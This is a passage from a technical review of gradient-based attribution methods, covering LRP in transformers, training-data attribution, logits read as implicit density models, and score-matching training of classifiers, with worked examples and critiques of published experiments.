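*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a different weakness in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which can assign different relevance to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function. A recent rule for transformers splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. For the function x₁x₂x₃ at the point (2, 3, 4), where its value is 24, this rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). The two networks have identical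 outputs and gradients, and setting any input to zero changes the result by 24 in both. Centring the logits cannot correct this difference, because it comes from the propagation rule, not the target.

You et al. also compared two versions of LRP on BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews. The version that treats attention weights as constants more closely matched the effect of removing single tokens, especially when applied to the middle and later layers. The version that propagates through the attention softmax did better in tests that delete or insert many tokens in order, so, as with GIM, the better method depended on whether the test changed one thing or many.

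### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Gradients can also link a prediction to the training documents that influenced it. Methods that do this differentiate with respect to the model's weights instead of its inputs, and compare the prediction's gradient with that of each training document. A document's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all its tokens, so tokens with larger contributions affect the comparison more.

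The standard target is the cross-entropy loss, which scales each token's contribution to the gradient by the saturating factor 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability. This factor is 0.001 for a token predicted with probability 0.999 and 0.8 for one predicted with probability 0.2, so if their log-odds gradients are equally large, the second token contributes 800 times as much. In a heat map for a single prediction, the factor rescales every value equally. When the loss is summed over several tokens, however, it can make the contribution of the token that states the fact negligible because the model has learned that token well.

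*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the correct source documents are known. In one example, a document stating the fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with cross-entropy and first with the log-odds. In another test, the simplest method, a dot product of gradients, found 1% of the correct documents with cross-entropy and 35% with the log-odds. Using the log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100%. Across several methods and datasets, the two changes together improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

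The invented facts make an unusually clean test, but using the log-odds also improved the performance of all three methods tested on an existing benchmark, by a factor of up to 4.9. This benchmark involves retraining the model without the documents identified as important.

### Specially trained language models

None of the studies cited here tests a language model trained with score matching or a gradient-norm penalty, so their results neither support nor contradict Srinivas and Fleuret's advice to use logit gradients only from such models. Applying that advice to language models would also require defining a density over embeddings or internal activations, because text consists of discrete tokens and a density over prompts has no gradient in the usual sense. Penalizing large gradients would not necessarily make attribution patching more accurate, because the method's error depends on how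 much the gradient changes between the two prompts. In the sigmoid example, the estimate fails because the gradient at the corrupted activation is already tiny.

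## Reading logits as a model of the data

The gradient maps of ordinary image classifiers often highlight the object in the photograph. This is puzzling, because a classifier could make the same predictions with almost any logit gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. The logit's gradient would then follow the structure of real images to the extent that this rough model is accurate.

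Probably only the coarse location of the highlighted area needs explaining, not its detail. Hooker and colleagues found that plain gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that ordinary networks and robust ones, which resist small adversarial changes to the image, highlight the same object. It also reports that map strength correlates with the strength of the image's edges at about −0.45 for an ordinary network and +0.56 for two robust ones. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) calls a plain classifier's gradients "perceptually meaningless noise".

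### From densities to softmax and back

Suppose that someone knows the probability density p(x | i) of the inputs in each class, and that all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class i:

p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

A softmax classifier can use the log-densities of the classes as its logits, fᵢ = log p(x | i). *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (Bridle, 1990) builds classifiers this way. One of them models each class as a round Gaussian with centre mᵢ and uses the logit −‖x − mᵢ‖². The logit's gradient with respect to x is 2(mᵢ − x), which points from the input to the class centre.

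Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, went in the other direction. They took the logits of any classifier and defined a joint density over inputs and classes:

p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(fᵢ(x)) over all classes, integrated over all inputs, which makes the total probability one. Summing the joint density over the classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) / Z. Dividing the joint density by p(x) returns the usual softmax, so this implicit density model always gives the same class probabilities as the classifier. Z must be finite, which bounded pixel values guarantee. The three-class example needs a similar limit on its inputs, because exp(2x₁) has an infinite integral over the whole plane.

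Nobody can compute Z for a realistic image classifier, but it does not depend on x and so drops out of the gradient. This leaves

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇fᵢ(x)

The logit gradient is therefore the score function of the implicit density for class i. Srinivas and Fleuret assume at this step that all classes are equally common, but the result holds without that assumption. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that the log-probability of a class is a constant, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero.

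Bridle's Gaussian classifier also shows that a classifier's predictions do not determine its implicit density. Its logit expands to 2mᵢ·x − ‖mᵢ‖² − ‖x‖², and the last term is the same for every class. Adding ‖x‖² to every logit removes that term and leaves an ordinary linear classifier with identical predictions. The gradient of the linear classifier's logit is 2mᵢ everywhere, so its implicit density keeps rising in the direction of mᵢ instead of peaking at the centre of the cloud, and no longer describes the cloud.

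### The two parts of a logit gradient

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and rearranging it gives

fᵢ = log pᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The last term is the log-sum-exp of all the logits, which equals log p(x) plus the constant log Z. The logit gradient is therefore the sum of a prediction part and a density part:

∇fᵢ = ∇log pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

The prediction part is the log-probability gradient. The density part describes how quickly the input becomes more typical under the implicit density, and it is the same for every class. For the first class of the three-class example at (1, 1), the split is

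(2, 0) = (0.670, −0.245) + (1.330, 0.245)

This explains the misleading zero. Raising x₂ makes the first class less probable but makes the input more typical by the same amount on the log scale. Adding 5x₂ to every logit changes only the density part, which becomes (1.330, 5.245).

The balance between the two parts depends on the model's confidence. At (5, 1), the prediction part has shrunk to (0.0003, −0.0001), and the density part supplies almost all of the logit gradient, (2, 0). A logit map for a confident prediction therefore shows almost only the density part.

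That does not mean that the network has learned anything extra about the data. If weight decay has made the average logit a constant m, as it tends to do under plain gradient descent, the log-sum-exp is

log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = m − (1/C) Σⱼ log pⱼ

The predictions then also determine the density part. The implicit density is high wherever the model assigns very low probability to most classes, so calling an input "typical" means little more than that the model classifies it confidently. In the centred version of the example, the density part at (1, 1) is (0.664, −0.089).

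### What training leaves free

The cross-entropy loss for the correct class i is −fᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), or equivalently −log p(x, i) + log p(x). Training lowers this loss but does not directly fit p(x) to the data.

Adversarial training minimises this loss on altered images. Adding the same function to every logit leaves that loss unchanged too, so adversarial training cannot rule out a shift either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) nonetheless cites Srinivas and Fleuret's result as a reason to guide image generation with adversarially trained classifiers, arguing that these classifiers' gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) measured how updates during adversarial training changed the log-sum-exp on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.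 The changes fluctuated around zero, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that classification does not optimise this quantity well.

Training can still affect the density indirectly. Consider one small gradient step on the logits themselves. It raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − pᵢ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. The log-sum-exp then changes in proportion to

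pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²

If the first class is correct at (1, 1), this is about 0.155. It is positive whenever the correct class has a probability between one half and one, so training tends to raise the implicit density at the training images. But a good density must also be lower at inputs that do not resemble the data, which the loss does not require. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore added a term that raises the log-sum-exp at real images and lowers it at images sampled from the model. Their network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design.

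Training a model to classify better can even make it a worse model of the data's density. Bridle trained the Gaussian classifier on two-dimensional measurements of speech in ten classes. Each Gaussian fits its class best when centred on the mean of that class's data, but training for classification moved the centres away from those means. Accuracy on unseen data rose from 68% to 78%, while the Gaussians fit the data less well.

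### Maximising logits and deleting pixels

Several methods visualise a class by changing an image step by step to raise the class's logit. In the density reading, each step increases the image's implicit density for that class. Adding random noise to each step would give Langevin sampling, a standard way of sampling from a density. Without the noise, the procedure moves towards a local peak of the density. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the resulting images may be of limited use for understanding how the model classifies.

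The three-class example supports them. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 5, gradient ascent on the first logit from (1, 1) leads to (5, 1), which the model confidently assigns to the first class. Subtracting 4x₁ from every logit preserves the predictions but changes the first logit to −2x₁. Gradient ascent then leads to (0, 1), where the first class has a probability of only 0.212 and the model predicts the second. Simonyan and colleagues made a shift of this kind when they generated class images, by subtracting a penalty on the size of the image from the logit. The penalty is the same for every class, so it changes which image scores highest without changing any prediction.

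A density can be good even if its peak looks odd. Grathwohl and colleagues note that a point can have a high density and still be nearly impossible to sample. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) peaks at zero, but almost all its samples lie about 55 units from that peak.

Changing an image to raise a class's log-probability instead of its logit leaves out the density part. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, did this starting from random noise and continued until the chosen class had a probability above 0.9. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. Raising the prediction part evidently does little to make an image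 resemble real ones. Zhu and colleagues compared the two targets on an adversarially trained network and got better pictures of ships by raising the logit, although they judged the pictures by eye. Their result is to be expected if that network's density part carried some information about real images.

The density reading also applies to removal tests. If deleting pixels changes the image from x to x + v, the change in the logit is

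fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) = log [p(x + v | i) / p(x | i)]

A test scored by logits therefore measures a density ratio, and maps score better when their deletions keep the image typical of its class under the implicit density. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret advise scoring by probability or accuracy. They add that a logit-scored test captures the density model's sensitivity and not the classifier's. This is a little too strong, because the change in the logit also includes the change in log pᵢ. In the three-class example, setting x₂ to 0 leaves the first logit unchanged because the log-probability rises by 0.168 while log p(x) falls by 0.168.

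### Does the implicit density resemble the data?

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look structured and explanatory because the implicit density of each class is close to the true density of its images. If so, the gradients should get better or worse as the match does. They tested this by training networks with better and worse implicit densities, but the hypothesis also implies that ordinary networks already have fairly good ones.

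Their own measurements suggest otherwise. They added random noise η to images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and averaged the ratio p(x + η | i) / p(x | i) over the dataset. An ordinary ResNet-18 gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. If the implicit density matched the data, the expected ratio could not exceed 1, because

∫ p(x | i) · [p(x + η | i) / p(x | i)] dx = ∫ p(x + η | i) dx ≤ 1

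The mismatch may come partly from the scale of the gradients. If a logit is linear near the image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives an average ratio of exp(σ²‖∇fᵢ‖²/2), which is above 1 whatever the gradient's direction. The gradients could therefore be much too large and still highlight sensible pixels, and rescaling the heat map would hide the error.

A more serious problem is that small deliberate changes to an image can greatly raise its implicit density. Beadini and Masi (2023) found this in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* when they attacked ordinary networks by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range to raise the loss. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, a threshold on the log-sum-exp caught 98.24% of the attacked images, with false alarms on 1.37% of clean images.

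This happens partly because the attack raises −log p(x, i) + log p(x), which favours changes that raise p(x). Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class lowered the density instead. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits, left it about the same. Even so, a good model of photographs should not assign an image a much higher density after someone adds faint, meaningless noise to it.

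The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) flags an input as unfamiliar if the log-sum-exp of its logits is too low. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this works better than using the softmax probabilities. An ordinary classifier's log-sum-exp therefore tends to be higher for familiar kinds of image.

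However, detecting unfamiliar images is a poor test of a density. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a model trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images, gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher density than a random photograph of a house number only about 5% of the time. Since a density model can fail so badly, a classifier's success at detection does not show that it has learned a good density. The classifier may just be less confident about unfamiliar images, which would lower the log-sum-exp whenever the average logit is constant.

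A constant average logit would still be a simpler explanation of the original puzzle. The gradients could then look structured just because the predictions depend on the object, even if the implicit density did not resemble the data at all. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they do not know why ordinary training would make the density resemble the data, but they suggest that SGD may implicitly penalise large gradients.

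Logit gradients can be unfaithful even when the logits model the data's density perfectly. Suppose two classes are round Gaussian clouds centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a classifier's logits are their log-densities, −(x₁ − 1)² − x₂² and −(x₁ + 1)² − x₂². Only x₁ affects the prediction, because the difference between the logits is 4x₁. But at (0.5, 1) the gradient of the first logit is (1, −2), so a heat map would show x₂ as the more important input. The gradient correctly indicates that reducing x₂ would make the input more typical, but this would not affect the choice between the classes.

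In a photograph, x₂ could be a background that is equally common in every class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, revise the hypothesis accordingly. They argue that gradients look meaningful when they follow the distribution of the parts of an image that distinguish the classes, rather than that of whole images. They attribute this to off-manifold robustness.

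## Training a classifier with score matching

If logit gradients improve when the logits model the data well, training the logits to model the data better should improve the gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with score matching, which fits a model's score function to that of the data. Grathwohl and colleagues had already trained a classifier's implicit density, but their method has to generate images from the model throughout training. Score matching needs no generated images, which Srinivas and Fleuret list as its advantage in slides for a talk. They list instability as its drawback.

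### Matching gradients instead of densities

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed the method for densities with a normalising constant that nobody can compute. That constant does not affect the score function, so the method looks for the model density p_θ whose score function is closest to that of the data density p_data:

J = ½ E ‖∇log p_θ(x) − ∇log p_data(x)‖²

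Here E is an average over the data. The data's score function is also unknown, so Hyvärinen uses integration by parts to remove it from the objective.

Write s for the model's score and s_data for the data's. Expanding the square gives ½‖s‖², which involves only the model, ½‖s_data‖², which the model cannot change, and the cross term −s·s_data. With a single input, s_data equals p′/p, where p is the data density, so the average of the product is

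∫ p (p′/p) s dx = ∫ p′ s dx = −∫ p s′ dx

The last step assumes that p times s goes to zero far from the data. The result contains only the derivative of the model's own score, averaged over the data, which anyone can estimate from a sample. Doing the same for every input gives

J = E [ tr ∇²log p_θ(x) + ½‖∇log p_θ(x)‖² ] + constant

The first term is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input. It measures how the log-density curves at x and is negative at a peak.

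A Gaussian shows what the two terms do. Suppose a model has the log-density −½m(x − c)² plus a constant, where m sets how narrow the peak is, and the data lie at an average squared distance of 4 from c. The curvature term is −m and the gradient term is 2m². Minimizing the gradient term alone would give m = 0, a flat density, while minimizing the curvature term alone would make the peak infinitely narrow. Their sum is smallest at m = ¼, which is the correct value for data with a variance of 4.

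Hyvärinen proves that J reaches zero only at the true density if exactly one setting of the model's parameters produces that density. For Gaussians, score matching gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood, the standard method. In a simulation with four mixed signals, the errors of score matching shrank as the sample grew from 500 to 16,000, and were slightly larger than those of maximum likelihood.

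The theory assumes continuous inputs that can take any value. Photographs satisfy this only roughly, because their pixel values are whole numbers in a fixed range. Overexposed pixels lie exactly at the upper end of that range, where the density does not fall to zero.

### What the objective fixes in a classifier

In a classifier, the logit gradient ∇fᵢ takes the place of the model's score. For an image of class i, the quantity to minimise is therefore

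tr ∇²fᵢ(x) + ½‖∇fᵢ(x)‖²

Unlike cross-entropy, the score-matching objective can change when the same function of the input is added to every logit. In the example with two round Gaussian clouds, the logits are the clouds' log-densities. Removing the part they share leaves the linear logits 2x₁ and −2x₁, which give the same predictions as the originals. Over the first cloud, the objective averages −4 + 2 = −2 for the original logits and 0 + 2 = 2 for the linear ones. The difference of 4 equals the linear classifier's error J.

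Adding a constant to one logit doesn't change the score matching loss, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Cross-entropy sets those constants, so in principle the two objectives together determine the logits almost completely.

Score matching does not necessarily determine the logit gradients in a way that helps explanation. At (0.5, 1), the log-densities have a larger derivative with respect to the irrelevant x₂ than to x₁, while the linear logits correctly have zero derivative with respect to x₂. In this example, perfect score matching would therefore replace a faithful attribution map with a misleading one. For real classifiers, score matching can improve attributions only if it corrects something more misleading than the density information it adds.

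The method also trains each logit's gradient only on images of its own class. This matters for mistakes, which are among the predictions people most want to explain. If the network mistakes a wolf for a husky, a map of the "husky" logit uses a gradient that score matching never fitted to images of wolves.

### Estimating the curvature with one extra pass

A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so computing its Hessian trace exactly would take thousands of backward passes. Hutchinson's estimator, an older method, approximates the trace by drawing a random vector v from a standard Gaussian and computing vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian. The expected value of vᵀHv equals the trace, but each draw still needs two backward passes.

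Srinivas and Fleuret replace these with a forward pass on a noisy copy of the image. For small noise v with standard deviation σ,

fᵢ(x + v) ≈ fᵢ(x) + ∇fᵢ(x)·v + ½ vᵀHv

Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to σ²/2 times the trace. Rearranging gives the estimate

h(x) = (2/σ²) E [ fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ]

If noise lowers the correct class's logit on average, h is negative and the image is near a peak of the implicit density. Minimising h therefore trains the network to give noisy images a lower logit than clean ones.

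Large noise makes the approximation inaccurate because the formula measures curvature too far from the image. As the noise shrinks, the middle term cancels less well in a single draw and adds 4‖∇fᵢ‖²/σ² to the variance of Hutchinson's estimator. In the two-cloud example at (0.5, 1), the true trace is −4, and a single draw has a standard deviation of about 45 when σ is 0.1 and 6 when σ is 1. The approximation stays accurate at the larger noise only because the logits here are exactly quadratic.

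Srinivas and Fleuret expect the problem to be mild in practice, because score matching also shrinks the gradient, which reduces the extra variance. Another forward pass on x − v would cancel the middle term exactly, which seems to be an improvement for little extra compute.

The whole method takes more computation than the estimate suggests, because the term ½‖∇fᵢ‖² still requires an input gradient, which training must then differentiate with respect to the weights. A gradient-norm penalty also requires both steps, so compared with that penalty, score matching adds only the extra forward pass.

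The curvature term also restricts the choice of network. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which make each logit piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore built all their networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

### Why naive training collapses

Hyvärinen's formula is correct for an average over the whole data distribution, but a network is trained on only a finite set of images. In the Gaussian example, suppose the data consist of a single point at c. The gradient term is then zero for any m, and the objective −m falls without limit as the peak narrows. A flexible network can do the same at every training image, with a flat spot exactly at the image and a steep drop around it. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the Hessian trace diverged to minus infinity and training failed.

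Earlier work on score matching had prevented this by adding noise to the inputs, which did not help here. They instead added a small penalty on the square of the trace. For an image of class i, the full loss is

L(x, i) = −log pᵢ(x) + λ [ h(x) + ½‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² + μ h(x)² ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, λ sets the overall strength of score matching, and μ sets the strength of the stabilising penalty. In the main experiment, λ was 10⁻³ and μ was 10⁻⁴.

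The penalty limits how sharp a peak the model learns, since h + μh² is smallest at h = −1/(2μ), which for this μ is −5,000, or about −1.6 per input value. Independent Gaussian pixels with unit variance, a common scaling, would need −1 each. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which makes the true density much narrower in many directions. A model trained with the stabilised objective therefore probably learns a density much less sharply peaked than the true one.

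The penalty μh² has a second effect when h is estimated from a single noisy copy. The average of a squared estimate includes its variance, so μh² also contributes 4μ‖∇fᵢ‖²/σ², which penalizes the gradient norm. With μ = 10⁻⁴, this term exceeds the explicit term ½‖∇fᵢ‖² if σ is below about 0.028. Score matching in this form may thus resemble a plain gradient penalty more than its derivation suggests.

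### Four networks on CIFAR-100

To test their hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One was a baseline and one used the loss above. A third, trained with "anti-score-matching", was meant to have a worse density model. Its training raised the Hessian trace until it reached 1,000, which tends to put the training images in dips of the implicit density instead of on peaks. The fourth used only a gradient-norm penalty, with a weight of 10⁻³.

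They then generated images from each network by starting with random inputs and using gradient ascent to raise a class's logit. They checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned each image to the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
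| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The network trained with anti-score-matching classified more accurately than the score-matched one, but its generated images were far less recognisable. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of what a network's logit gradients look like.

The recognition scores are weaker evidence about density. None of the images looked realistic, although those from the score-matched and penalised networks were smoother. Gradient ascent finds peaks of the density, which can be very different from typical samples. Srinivas and Fleuret's poster reports Langevin sampling, while the paper describes gradient ascent without noise. The score also doesn't measure variety, so a network that produced one good image per class would get a perfect score.

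Using another network to score the images is also a problem, because part of each score may reflect weaknesses the networks share. The scoring network recognised the ordinary network's noisy images 59.47% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among a hundred classes. Patterns that fool one network often fool others trained on the same data, even if people see only noise.

The second measure was the density ratio under random noise. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones at low levels of noise, and the anti-score-matched network did so at even lower levels. The score-matched and penalised networks tolerated more noise. But the ratio depends on fᵢ(x + η) − fᵢ(x), where η is the noise, and score matching directly lowers the average of this difference. The result therefore confirms that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence of a good density.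 The gradient-norm penalty would bring the ratio closer to 1 simply by making the gradients small.

### Removing pixels

For the removal test, Srinivas and Fleuret ranked the pixels of each image by the network's logit gradients. They replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean pixel value and measured how often the network still classified the images correctly.

The score-matched and penalised networks kept the most accuracy, and the anti-score-matched network kept the least. The test gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Heat maps from the first two networks looked more like the objects in the photographs, though this is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

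These comparisons have a serious confound, which Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge. They compare different networks, whereas removal tests normally compare several maps of one network. A network with small gradients changes its output less when pixels change, so it may keep more of its accuracy even if its map is poor. Deleting pixels at random would help to separate the two effects, because if the score-matched network also kept its accuracy then, its robustness would explain the result. The published curves do not show how much more accuracy each network keeps when pixels are deleted according to its own map than when they are deleted at random, which would be a more useful measure.

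Srinivas and Fleuret tried to remove the confound by using the gradients of all four networks to explain only the baseline network. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks again did best, and those of the anti-score-matched network did worst. But this experiment tests whether another network's map can substitute for the baseline's own, rather than whether a map is faithful to the network that produced it.

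Even without the confound, the test would leave out a comparison that matters to practitioners, because it used logit gradients for every network. If ordinary training leaves something misleading in the part that all the logits share, using the gradient of the log-odds or a centred logit would remove it without retraining or losing accuracy. Score matching would be worth the retraining and lost accuracy only if its gradients were also better than the gradients of those two targets in an ordinary network.

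### Density or smoothness?

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a better density model gives better gradients, but the results for the gradient-norm penalty complicate this. The penalty has no curvature term, and in Hyvärinen's analysis the gradient term alone favours a flat density. Yet the penalty produced more recognisable images than score matching (80.07% against 72.75%) and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 5.8 for score matching.

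They call this surprising and suggest that penalised networks model the density without being explicitly trained to, but they leave the reason open. A simpler reading is that smoothness explains the results. Score matching and the penalty both shrink the gradients, while anti-score-matching rewards strong upward curvature and may well make them larger and rougher. Either density or smoothness could then produce the same ranking of the four networks. Researchers could separate the two by training networks whose gradients have the same average size but whose Hessian traces differ.

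The comparison is somewhat unfair to score matching, because the main experiment used a fairly poor setting for it. An appendix reports a sweep over twenty combinations of λ and μ. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the share of generated images recognised.

| μ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 48.68 / 51.60 | 64.64 / 56.78 | 69.85 / 41.30 | 73.29 / 68.94 | 75.43 / 82.81 |
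| 10⁻³ | 64.57 / 58.90 | 71.37 / 40.72 | 73.97 / 72.07 | 75.37 / 85.64 | 75.90 / 66.11 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 64.75 / 76.46 | 72.34 / 73.39 | 75.65 / 79.39 | 76.40 / 63.96 | 76.77 / 65.91 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.08 / 0.97 | 34.46 / 3.3 | 72.97 / 61.52 | 74.80 / 78.41 | 75.91 / 65.52 |

The best setting for recognition reached 85.64%, with a classification accuracy of 75.37%. Score matching can therefore beat the penalty's recognition score of 80.07%, but only two of the twenty settings did. Srinivas and Fleuret report just one setting for the penalty, and picking the best of twenty results tends to overstate a method's performance. At every setting, the network trained with score matching classified less accurately than the ordinary network.

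Accuracy mostly rises as score matching gets weaker. The two failures at the bottom left, with accuracies of 9.08% and 34.46%, are consistent with a stabilising penalty that is too weak for the strength of score matching.

Recognition varied much less regularly. With μ at 10⁻³, it was 58.90%, 40.72%, 72.07%, 85.64% and then 66.11% as λ fell. The setting with 40.72% did considerably worse than ordinary training, although it used the same λ as the main experiment and differed only in having a stronger stabiliser. Even at λ = 10⁻⁶, where score matching has very little weight, recognition ranged from 65.52% to 82.81%.

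If the cause is random variation between training runs, the seven-point gap between score matching and the gradient penalty means little. The paper reports the main setting twice, with 72.75% and 73.39% recognised, and the small difference is some evidence against this explanation. But one pair of results can't establish how much runs vary, and both figures may come from a single training run. Several runs at each setting would settle whether random variation is the cause.

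The uneven sweep could have been a good test of the hypothesis that better density models have better gradients. If they do, the network with 85.64% recognition should do much better in the removal test than the one with 40.72%. But the sweep reports only accuracy and recognition, so it doesn't show whether a practitioner should choose the setting with the most recognisable images.

### Later classifiers that also model their data

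Independent replications of the four-network experiment are hard to find. Work on classifiers that also serve as density models has continued, but mostly with other aims and training methods.

The main alternative is still the joint energy-based model of Grathwohl and colleagues. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes its usual training, which generates images for each update with about 20 steps of noisy gradient ascent. The paper lists better calibration (confidence that matches accuracy), detection of unfamiliar inputs and adversarial robustness as the reported benefits, though nearly all the evidence comes from images.

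Denoising score matching is another approach, which avoids second derivatives by adding noise to an image and training the model's gradient to point back towards the original. The model then learns the score function of slightly blurred data. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) uses this objective, but trains a separate network on the activations and gradients of a frozen classifier, so the classifier's logit gradients don't change. The paper also describes an earlier hybrid, the Energy-based Classifier and Generator, which trains a single classifier both to classify and to generate. This is closer to Srinivas and Fleuret's design, although the classifier also needs the noise level of its input.

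Density training alone does not make the logits stable. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images changed a network's energy (its negative unnormalised log-density). The average change was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for a joint energy-based model and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. Their method, which combines density training with adversarial training, reduced the change to 0.89. The resulting network classified 66.12% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 7.28% for the joint energy-based model. They present the method as a way to improve accuracy, robustness and image generation, not explanation.

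In *Joint Flow Matching*, McAlister and Szymanski (2026) aim for interpretability with a model that has no single logit to differentiate. The model learns a reversible path that turns noise into an image while turning the image's label into noise. Running the path backwards classifies images, with 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To explain what the model associates with a class, they convert a photograph of a cat to noise, change the label and run the path forwards. In one example, a hand holding the cat stayed in place across different labels, suggesting that the model did not associate it with the class. In another, a horizon appeared in a plain background when the label was changed to "ship" or "truck".

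These examples suggest specific hypotheses about what the model has learned, such as a link between horizons and ships. McAlister and Szymanski support these hypotheses only with pictures. They could test the link by removing the horizon from real photographs of ships and measuring how often the classification changes.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactual explanations in the training objective. A counterfactual is an altered input that would lead the model to choose a different class. The method generates counterfactuals during training, then raises the target class's logit at real examples of that class and lowers it at the counterfactuals. This resembles the training of joint energy-based models, with counterfactuals in place of generated samples. The method is meant to make the alterations plausible and possible to act on, which could happen without the model's gradient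 maps becoming more faithful.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later experiment on attribution maps in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained eleven joint energy-based models with the same architecture and data, varying a weight α from 0 (classification only) to 1 (density only) in steps of 0.1. The ImageNet models used compressed images from a pretrained autoencoder, and the researchers projected the maps back to pixels. They compared the maps with regions that people had marked as useful for recognising each object.

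The maps agreed most with people at α = 0.3. They were diffuse and fragmented for the classification-only model, and lost focus again when density training had too much weight. This fits the revised view that useful-looking gradients follow the features that distinguish classes rather than everything in the image. It fits less well with the original hypothesis that a closer match to the data always helps. However, the model never learns to classify at α = 1, so the result there provides little evidence about explaining a classifier.

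Agreement with human clicks measures how plausible a map is, but Chang Ortega and colleagues treat it as a measure of the visual evidence a model uses. A model could rely on the background while its map highlights the animal. Deleting the regions that the α = 0.3 model highlights, and comparing the effect with that of deleting regions in random order, would test whether its maps are faithful.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also studies how training affects ordinary gradient explanations, but without a density model. Natural training gave noisy saliency maps, and adversarial training gave sharper ones that were sometimes unstable. Combining adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps made the saliency maps sparse and coherent, and people in a user study found these explanations more sufficient and trustworthy.

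## How gradient penalties and adversarial training change input gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret found that a plain penalty on large gradients did about as well as score matching, although it has no term that fits the data's density. Adversarial training also gives sharper-looking gradient maps. Neither method distinguishes realistic changes to an image from unrealistic ones, so it is not obvious why they make the maps follow the objects in photographs more closely. The most likely reason is that ordinary classifiers have a lot of sensitivity they do not need, and both methods reduce it.

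### Penalties, noise and worst-case images

A gradient-norm penalty adds the squared length of an input gradient to the usual loss ℓ:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ ‖∇f(x)‖²

The constant λ sets its strength. Training on noisy inputs has nearly the same effect. Suppose a model with one output f learns to match a target y by minimising the squared error, and each input receives fresh Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, the average error is

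E (f(x + u) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr ∇²f(x)

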